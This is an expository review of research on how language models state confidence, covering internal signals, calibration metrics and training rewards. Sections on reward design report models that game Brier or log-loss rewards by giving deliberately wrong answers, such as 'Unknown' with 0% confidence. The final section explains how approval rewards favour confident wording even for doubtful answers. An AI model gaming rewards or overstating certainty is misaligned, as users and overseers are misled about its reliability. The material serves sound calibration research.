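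For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations for 25 answers it had given very high confidence and, separately, for 25 it had given very low confidence, then took the difference between the two averages. All 50 answers were right, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. The same change at the final colon had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

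In the patching experiment, researchers replaced the tokens of the answer with an uninformative average, which reduced Gemma's confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations only at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. The line break therefore carries some of the information, but other routes may contribute.

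The line break might carry the content of the answer rather than a signal about confidence. To check this, the researchers swapped the line break's activations between unrelated questions. Gemma's confidence fell when a question with a high rating received activations from one with a low rating, and it rose when the swap was reversed. These changes were much larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which controlled for general disruption.

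They also blocked the attention links through which one token draws on another:

- Blocking the final colon from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control.
- With a short prompt, blocking it from the line break changed about 21%.
- Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, and this worked at earlier layers.

The order is consistent with a signal passing from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information can travel through the many tokens in between.

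The stored signal contains more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But it may not be about correctness, since the average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better (AUROC 0.75) than Gemma's stated confidence did (0.71).

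Most of the results held for maths and multiple-choice questions, for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In Magistral, disrupting only the line break did not affect confidence, probably because the written reasoning contained the same information.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined whether the internal signal for stated confidence matches the one for accuracy. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model attempt every question 50 times and measured accuracy as the share of right answers. They then trained one probe to predict this share and another to predict the model's stated confidence.

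Both probes worked. In the Qwen base model, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. Each probe has a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal). For the two probes it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, which is about what one would expect from two random directions, since activations have thousands of dimensions.

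Orthogonal directions can still give related readings. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the activations and the other reads only the second. Their cosine similarity is 0, but if the two numbers have a correlation of 0.4, so do the readings. Miao and Ungar therefore compared groups of directions as well. The strongest correlation between any combination of accuracy directions and any combination of confidence directions was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, and the highest in any layer was 0.40. Removing ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, while removing ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The two signals seem largely separate but weakly linked.

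The relation also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar redefined each direction as the average activations for high values minus the average for low ones. When the prompt asked Qwen only to rate its chance of solving a problem, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. These extremes come from different layers, but the second prompt gave negative values throughout.

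They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances of success. Their setup doesn't test that explanation well. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations they describe using come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The reversal may therefore result from the prompt's wording or from preparation for the task, so it doesn't show that written reasoning distorts confidence.

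Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence, in two stages:

1. Before the model answers, the probe estimates its chance of being right. The researchers adjust this estimate using questions kept aside for the purpose.
2. In a separate run that asks only for confidence, they steer the model toward that estimate. They have measured beforehand how much steering produces each level of stated confidence, so every question gets its own amount.

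The results on maths problems, with ECE in percentage points, were:

| Model | Ordinary stated confidence | SteerConf | Two-stage steering | Reduction from ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

SteerConf, an earlier method, combines the ratings a model gives under cautious and confident instructions. Miao and Ungar describe their own improvement as four- to sevenfold, although the figures in their table range from 3.4 to 10.6. Each confidence in the comparison is an average over 50 steered responses, so a confidence taken from a single response would be less stable.

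The researchers conclude that the model is poorly calibrated because it fails to use information it already has. The accuracy probe supports the claim that the model has this information. The correction is weaker evidence about the model's own process, because the number comes from an outside probe that the researchers trained on graded answers, and steering only makes the model write that number. Showing users the probe's estimate directly would be simpler, but the results table doesn't include that option.

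### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies examined different stages and asked different questions, so their findings may conflict less than they seem to. One appears to show that stated confidence reflects a sophisticated self-evaluation, and the other that it has almost nothing to do with accuracy.

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
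| When the model gives its confidence | After seeing its answer | Before solving the problem |
| Question | Which activations produce the rating? | Do accuracy and stated confidence share a direction? |
| Main evidence | Changing activations and observing the rating | Probes and the angle between directions |

Model size is unlikely to explain everything, since both studies included versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The timing matters more, because in their main comparison Miao and Ungar examined the model before it had answered. That comparison therefore did not cover the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found, which the model computes from its finished answer.

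Steering and patching can show that a signal causes a model's stated confidence without showing that the signal is a good guide to errors. For example, Miao and Ungar reliably raised and lowered stated confidence by steering along a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for accuracy.

In a later experiment, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer a question and then rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Across eight models and several question sets and formats, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

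This gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its confidence determines that choice, while correctness also depends on facts the model may lack. So Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that did not write out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether they would withhold the answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

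Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer. The probes predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only about 0.66. The directions for choice and correctness were roughly orthogonal, and steering along a direction for stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. This suggests that the stored signal mostly represents how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The gap between the two AUROCs is somewhat weaker evidence for this than its size suggests, because a model's own choice should be easier to predict from its activations than a fact about the world.

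The stored state seems to contain some information about errors that the stated number leaves out. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that activations at the same position predicted error detection better than stated confidence alone. The activations also predicted which errors the model could correct, while stated confidence and token probabilities did not. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly describes uninformative stated confidence as a readout failure, in which the signal exists but does not reach the output.

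Whether a stated confidence is faithful depends on which internal state it is supposed to describe. Gemma's stated confidence follows the signal stored after the answer fairly closely, but that signal predicts errors only moderately well. A stated confidence could faithfully reflect the model's tendency to keep its answer and still mislead a user who reads it as the probability that the answer is right.

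This matters for training on human expectations, which could change the stored signal or only the last step, where the model turns it into a number. To find out which, testers could compare activations at the line break before and after training, then count errors to see whether any change made the signal more accurate. Kumaran and colleagues propose a similar test for prompts that tell a model to sound uncertain, but they have not run it.

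### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They studied two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers took wrong answers to which a model had given high confidence and replaced each with the right answer, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In some cases, the model became much less confident even though the answer was now correct. The researchers used these cases to trace which connections between components accounted for the difference. About 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce more than 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over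 low ones. The components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers, and within each model they were largely the same across question sets.

Zhao and colleagues then tried other replacements to see whether it mattered if the new answer was true. In one example, Qwen had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. Qwen's preference for high numbers was about 10 before any replacement, and the table gives the average change.

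| Replacement | Example | Average change | Top ten components shared with the original test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | "politician" | −8.50 | 10 |
| Right answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell about as much with a right answer as with an absurd one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in whatever the model has answered, whether or not it is true. They also found little overlap between these components and those that retrieve facts for the answer.

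However, the researchers' choice of cases limits this conclusion. They selected only questions on which the right answer had made the model less confident, so the model probably did not recognize the right answer to them. When the researchers traced questions on which the right answer had made the model more confident, none of the top ten components were the same as in the first set. The models may therefore have other components that do respond to the truth when the model has learned the relevant fact.

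Reducing the influence of the top ten components improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the best steering setting cut Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 and Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111. On multiple-choice questions, ECE fell by 57% for Llama and 33% for Qwen.

For Llama, the setting with the best ECE again did not have the best Brier score. Its Brier score was 0.161, while a slightly weaker setting had a better Brier score of 0.146 and an ECE of 0.063. Accuracy was the same at both settings because the model had already answered before the researchers intervened. The stronger setting therefore probably made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, even though average confidence moved closer to accuracy.

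Platt scaling, a much simpler correction, uses a sample of graded answers to fit a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into a better-calibrated number. It had a lower ECE than the internal interventions in all four combinations of model and question set that Zhao and colleagues compared. They don't claim to have the best calibration method, and their interventions are mainly useful as evidence about what drives the stated number.

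### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six instruction-tuned models to rate how likely multiple-choice answers were to be right. The same answers appeared as the model's own reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

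With every method of asking, models were more confident in an answer presented as their own reply than in one from the user. On average, confidence was 18 percentage points higher when models gave a percentage and 27 points higher when they chose a phrase such as "high" or "somewhat low". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with an 11-point difference for percentages. Since only one of the four options for each question was right, a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals ranged from about 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own reply and from 135% to 243% for answers from the user.

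Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats an answer as more reliable because the model appears to have generated it. But the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so most of these were answers the model would not have chosen. The final question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for part of the difference.

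Zhao and colleagues also placed the replacement answers in the model's own reply, yet its confidence fell sharply. This suggests that ownership is only part of the explanation. A model seems to be somewhat more confident in anything that appears in its own reply, and more confident still in an answer it actually produced.

Instruction tuning may strengthen such habits, partly because raters tend to prefer confident answers. In the same experiments, instruction tuning raised the average ECE of the models' answer probabilities by 13 percentage points, and using the chat format added almost 3 more.

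The proposed remedy is to put the model's answer in the user's message before asking for a rating. This improved calibration on maths problems and open-ended questions as well, without retraining. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the models' confidence often did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, so developers using this method should also check its effect on AUROC.

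## Training stated confidence on correctness or on the model's own consistency

A language model's activations contain information about its likely errors that its stated confidence leaves out. Developers can train the model to report more of this information without asking anyone what confidence would seem reasonable. They can grade the model's answers against an answer key and train its confidence to predict the grades. They can also train its confidence to match how consistently it answers questions, which requires only the model and a set of questions.

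### Learning from past accuracy

In an early experiment, described in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic questions, using correctness as the target. Human doubt would have been a poor guide because GPT-3's abilities were so unlike people's. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at problems such as 2 × 3 × 7.

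The researchers divided the questions into narrow types by operation, number of digits and number format, then measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They used that percentage as the confidence label for every answer of that type, right or wrong. Some labels were bound to be poor. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 usually failed to multiply two-digit numbers.

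After training on addition and subtraction, the model was tested on new kinds of questions. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always reporting the constant confidence that had worked best in training. Its confidence on these questions was too low, and GPT-3 answered them correctly much more often than the training questions. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155, about the same as the constant's 0.153.

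Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had merely learned simple rules, such as lower confidence for longer numbers. They fitted a small statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. In this separate comparison, GPT-3's confidence had a clearly better Brier score than the statistical model on multiplication and division (0.127 compared with 0.177), but not a clearly better one on questions with several right answers (0.290 compared with 0.297).

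Showing GPT-3 fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training it on thousands. Fifty examples cover few of the question types, so GPT-3 probably already had some information about its own accuracy. The researchers note that good calibration alone would not prove this, since a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

### A reward for right answers and honest confidence

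Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning a more principled method than training on fixed labels. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts questions and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and claiming certainty never lowers the reward.

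Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. With $c$ for the stated confidence and $y$ for the outcome, as before, the reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one costs 0.25. If an answer has a chance $a$ of being right, the average reward is

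$$\mathbb{E}[R] = a(2c-c^2) - (1-a)c^2 = a^2 - (c-a)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $c = a$, so the model gets the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining $a^2$ rises with $a$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on more questions of this kind and on six other datasets.

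| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Brier score, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate model predicting errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
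| Correctness reward and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures for the correctness reward alone are what one would expect from a model that reports nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the penalty reduced ECE to 0.03 and barely affected accuracy. But a model with 62.1% accuracy could get a Brier score of 0.235 by reporting 62.1% every time. Most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 could therefore come from lower average confidence, and only about 0.025 from giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct.

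The researchers also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Asking for this analysis without the new reward only reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. With the new reward but no written analysis, ECE was 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward, written differently, and got a larger improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. At that accuracy, reporting 35.8% confidence on every answer would give a Brier score of 0.230. The share of errors with confidence above 70%, which they class as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

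Guo and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after training. In the original model, the state from which it produces the confidence number favoured high values for right and wrong answers alike. After training, that state favoured low values for many wrong answers, but the model's representations otherwise changed little. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal that was already present. This is plausible and fits Miao and Ungar's success in predicting accuracy from the activations of models without such training. But the similarity between the representations before and after training does not show how well the original signal predicted errors. A probe trained on the original model's activations would test that more directly.

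In a second experiment, the model learned to write a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, using it gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%, a threshold set by the choice of points. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. This training changed the model's later layers more than confidence training did.

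### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

A slightly different reward, the Brier penalty alone, can have much worse effects. If an answer has probability $a$ of being right, the best possible average reward is $-a(1-a)$, which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on the Brier penalty or log loss alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

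Adding a reward for correctness does not always solve the problem. If the Brier penalty counts double, honest reporting earns an average of

$$a - 2a(1-a) = a(2a-1)$$

This is negative when the chance of being right is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, which is better than an honest attempt at a hard question would score on average. If the reward combines correctness with log loss, the threshold is about 65%. The accuracy figures below are for Tan and colleagues' version of HotpotQA, which also had missing paragraphs.

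| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some responses were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On BigMath, a set of maths problems, the double penalty did almost no harm, so a bad incentive does not always change what a model does.

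Tan and colleagues also designed a series of rewards under which honest reporting is always best, but that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. A perfect learner would report the same confidence under all of them. Real models mostly became more overconfident under the rewards that penalized overconfidence least. This gives developers some control where one kind of error is more dangerous, as with medical advice. But the reward that penalized overconfidence most reduced accuracy on the easier problems in another maths dataset from 53% to 33%, even though it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

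### Confidence that stays on a few values

Even when honest reporting gets the highest reward, training may not produce it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three recent models and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. Even for wrong answers, the stated confidence was mostly one of a few high values.

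Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. Suppose the model states the confidence value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Let $u_i$ be the average reward for stating that value and $J$ the average over all values, weighted by how often the model states them. The training signal that makes $c_i$ more or less likely is then

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If a model outputs "40%" once in a thousand attempts, $\pi_i$ is 0.001, so the signal in favour of "40%" is tiny even if it is the most accurate report.

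Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. During training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model mainly shifted between a few common confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the final tests, however, average AUROC on eight maths benchmarks was 0.82, up from 0.72 for the original model.

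Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. For each question, they sample 50 answers and calculate the share $s$ that are right. The confidence target for an answer with outcome $y$ is

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}y$$

If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target confidence is 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones, so the average target is still 60%. This mixture does not pull confidence away from the model's accuracy, as mixing in human expectations can, because both parts come from the model's own results.

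The researchers then choose equal numbers of answers for each target value so that the model trains on the whole range. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state confidence from all the selected answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it does not imitate its own mistakes.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
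| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested. On its own, it almost halved ECE on tasks outside maths but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average but less useful for finding errors.

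### Training hedges on agreement between answers

Training on consistency aims for faithful uncertainty, as Yona, Aharoni and Geva defined it in 2024. For a response with $n$ claims, their score averages the gap between decisiveness and confidence over the claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_j) - \mathrm{conf}(A_j)\bigr|$$

Suppose a response states without hedging that a film came out in 1998 and says that a certain person "probably" directed it. None of the new samples contradict the date, but half of them name another director. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, the gaps are 0 and 0.2 and the score is 0.9. The calculation doesn't use the film's real release date or director.

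Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, turned this measure into a training method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning:

1. Sample ten answers to a question from the model.
2. Split each answer into claims. (The researchers skipped this step in their experiments because almost every answer made only one claim.)
3. For each claim, work out how often the other nine answers contradict it.
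4. Add a hedge that fits the result, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% confidence, "likely" for 55% to 70% or "certain" above 90%.
5. Join the hedged claims into a response and train the model on it.

The method uses human judgement only to set what the hedges mean, based on research into how people translate such phrases into probabilities. Nobody has to judge which answers are right or which questions seem hard. The method also keeps all ten answers instead of just the most common one. If a model names one director in six samples and another in four, it should still do so after training, but with suitable hedges.

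They trained three models on 5,654 questions from PopQA. Before training, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53 for faithfulness, barely above the 0.5 they would score if their wording were unrelated to their uncertainty. Asking these original models to express uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59. Training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79 when another language model worked the hedges into the training answers. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and how the hedges were added.

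Some of the trained model's answers sound strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that "it is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". The hedge fits an answer that most of the model's other samples contradict, but a person would probably have said "I don't know" or offered the name as a guess.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, RLMF, that also takes its target from agreement between samples. RLMF trains the stated confidence or hedge while largely preserving the model's distribution of answers.

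Prompting can also improve faithfulness without training. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to write instructions for another to reflect on its certainty and express it in the answer. In tests on 14 models and ten datasets, this improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred these answers 83% of the time over answers produced by simply asking the model to express uncertainty.

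Liu and colleagues also tested existing methods that align confidence with accuracy. These mostly failed to improve faithfulness and in some cases reduced it.

Faithfulness scores depend on the language model that judges how decisive an answer sounds. In one of Liu and colleagues' checks, their judge's scores correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of the same hedges, while scores from the 2024 set-up correlated at only 0.21. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

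### When the model is consistently wrong

To see how the two targets differ, suppose a model answers 100 questions: 60 on facts it has learned correctly, 20 on misconceptions it has absorbed and 20 on obscure facts. On each misconception, it gives the same wrong answer every time. On each obscure fact, its samples split evenly between the right answer and one wrong answer.

| | Known facts | Misconceptions | Obscure facts |
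| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement between samples | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Confidence trained on consistency | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Confidence trained on correctness, if the model can recognize its misconceptions | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Confidence trained on correctness, if it cannot | 75% | 75% | 50% |

In the last row, the model cannot distinguish misconceptions from known facts, so the best confidence it can report is the average accuracy of the two groups.

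| Target | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Correctness, misconceptions recognized | 0 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Correctness, misconceptions not recognized | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Training on correctness lowers faithfulness here because the model reports doubt even about questions it answers the same way every time. This is one way better calibration could reduce faithfulness, as Liu and colleagues found.

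The example also supports a claim in Yona and colleagues' 2026 argument for faithfulness, that models may not be able to tell all their errors from their knowledge. If the model can't recognize its misconceptions, training on correctness gives the same AUROC as training on consistency, so it is no better for deciding which answers to check first.

But that person still needs to know how many of the answers are likely to be wrong. The consistency-trained model reports 100% on 80 answers, of which 20 are wrong. If it reported 75% on those answers, the person would at least have reason not to rely on any of them for an important decision.

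Yona and colleagues' own argument that faithful hedges are useful assumes calibration. They consider a group of answers in which the model has 60% intrinsic confidence. If that confidence is well calibrated, 60% of the answers are right, and hedging preserves useful information that a refusal to answer would discard. Without calibration, perhaps only 30% are right, and the hedge misleads people. They also compare a trustworthy model to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. Patients value that distinction largely because firm diagnoses are usually right.

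The same difficulty affects Yona and colleagues' proposal that AI agents use their uncertainty to decide when to search for information. An agent that is consistently wrong would not register uncertainty, so it would not search. Yona and colleagues accept that such errors will remain and look to improvements in the model's knowledge to reduce them.

Some researchers expect better probes to find a more reliable signal of truth inside models. Yona and colleagues doubt this, partly because existing probes work poorly on new kinds of data. The training results give some support to both views, since AUROC reached 0.86 on maths but only about 0.7 on tasks unlike the training data.

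The error rate is more useful to most users than consistency, which is better treated as evidence about the error rate. A system could also report both, for example by saying that it always gives this answer but such answers are right only 75% of the time.

### Making consistency more informative

Training can also change the model's answers so that consistency becomes a better sign of correctness. Yu and colleagues point out that an ordinary correctness reward is zero for every wrong answer, whether or not the wrong answers agree. A model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer, which then looks as certain as a right one.

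They add a reward that depends on agreement between samples. If a share $g$ of the other samples agrees with an answer, the extra reward is $g$ when the answer is right and $1-g$ when it is wrong. This trains the model to repeat the same answer across samples when it is right and to vary its answers when it is wrong. For example, if five of eight samples give the same wrong answer, each agrees with four of the seven others and earns 3/7. If those five give different wrong answers, each earns 1.

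With this method, developers calculate the model's confidence from the spread of meanings across several samples instead of asking the model to state it. For three models, ECE averaged over four datasets fell from 0.17–0.26 to 0.11–0.13, and AUROC rose from 0.74–0.79 to 0.80–0.87. The method needs an answer key for training, and repeated sampling makes it slower to use than asking for a number. However, Yu and colleagues found that a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward often stated different confidence for answers with the same meaning.

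Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for several kinds of self-consistency. They treat calibration as agreement between a model's description of itself and its behaviour, but note that it still needs an outside source of truth because a model cannot grade its own answers. They also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency objective in useless ways, so consistency training should accompany ordinary training.

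For stated confidence, one such solution is a model that gives the same answer every time and always says it is certain. It would be perfectly faithful, however often it was wrong. Eikema and colleagues reduce this risk by adding hedges to answers that they sampled before training. A method that directly rewarded a match between confidence and consistency would need another safeguard, such as a reward for correctness.

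### New tasks and hidden errors

Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.03 on questions like its training questions and 0.21 on the other datasets. One possible reason is that two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one necessary paragraph. A model could learn to lower its confidence when it notices a gap in the evidence, but that cue is absent from a maths problem or a trivia question with no paragraphs. More generally, the same internal sign of certainty may correspond to 80% accuracy on one task and 40% on another.

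Good average calibration can also hide a source of error on familiar tasks. In the misconceptions example, the model that can't recognize misconceptions has an ECE of zero but reports 75% confidence on 20 answers that are all wrong.

Testers can find some problems with stated confidence without an answer key. Like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Damani and colleagues added up the confidence their model gave to different answers to the same question. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though still closer to 100% than without the Brier penalty.

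Hedges trained on consistency seem to transfer better. The largest model Eikema and colleagues trained scored 0.78 for faithfulness on PopQA and 0.76 and 0.77 on two other datasets. However, all three datasets consist of short factual questions, and the error rate behind each hedge can vary even when the faithfulness score is stable. For example, answers the model calls "likely" might be right 65% of the time on one dataset and 40% on another.

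Both kinds of training can also teach shortcuts, such as hedging on every rare name. Yona and colleagues add that fixed training examples go out of date as the model changes. If the model has since learned a fact, training it to say "I don't know" about that fact teaches it to report doubt it does not have. They suggest comparing models to test whether a model draws on its own state. If a second model, trained on the same labels, predicts the first model's consistency just as well, the first may be relying on features of the questions that any model could use.

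## Training stated confidence on how listeners and raters respond

A model that accurately estimates its chance of being right can still mislead people if they misread how it expresses that estimate. Developers can address this by training the model on how people respond to its answers. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on people's approval. Another version uses an answer key and rewards the model when people accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. When an answer is probably wrong, the first reward still encourages the model to seek approval, while the second encourages it to express enough doubt that people reject the answer.

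### Why approval favours confident wording

Suppose an answer has a chance $a$ of being right. A listener who can't check it accepts it with probability $s$, which depends only on the wording. If every acceptance earns the model a point, the average reward is $s$, so the most convincing wording is best for every answer, however doubtful. If the model instead earns a point for each accepted right answer and each rejected wrong one, the average reward is

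$$a s + (1-a)(1-s) = (1-a) + (2a-1)s$$

More convincing wording now helps only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. If listeners accept 90% of confident answers and 10% of hedged ones, the average rewards are:

| Chance of being right | Wording | Reward for approval | Reward for checked reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Confident | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 30% | Hedged | 0.10 | 0.66 |
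| 80% | Confident | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 80% | Hedged | 0.10 | 0.26 |

These acceptance rates are realistic. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the first words of an AI system's reply to each. Participants chose either to rely on the system or to look up the answer later. They relied on the system after about 90% of confident openings, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose to look up the answer after about 90% of hedged ones. They also relied on it after about 90% of plain openings, such as "It's", so a model can sound confident just by leaving out the hedge.

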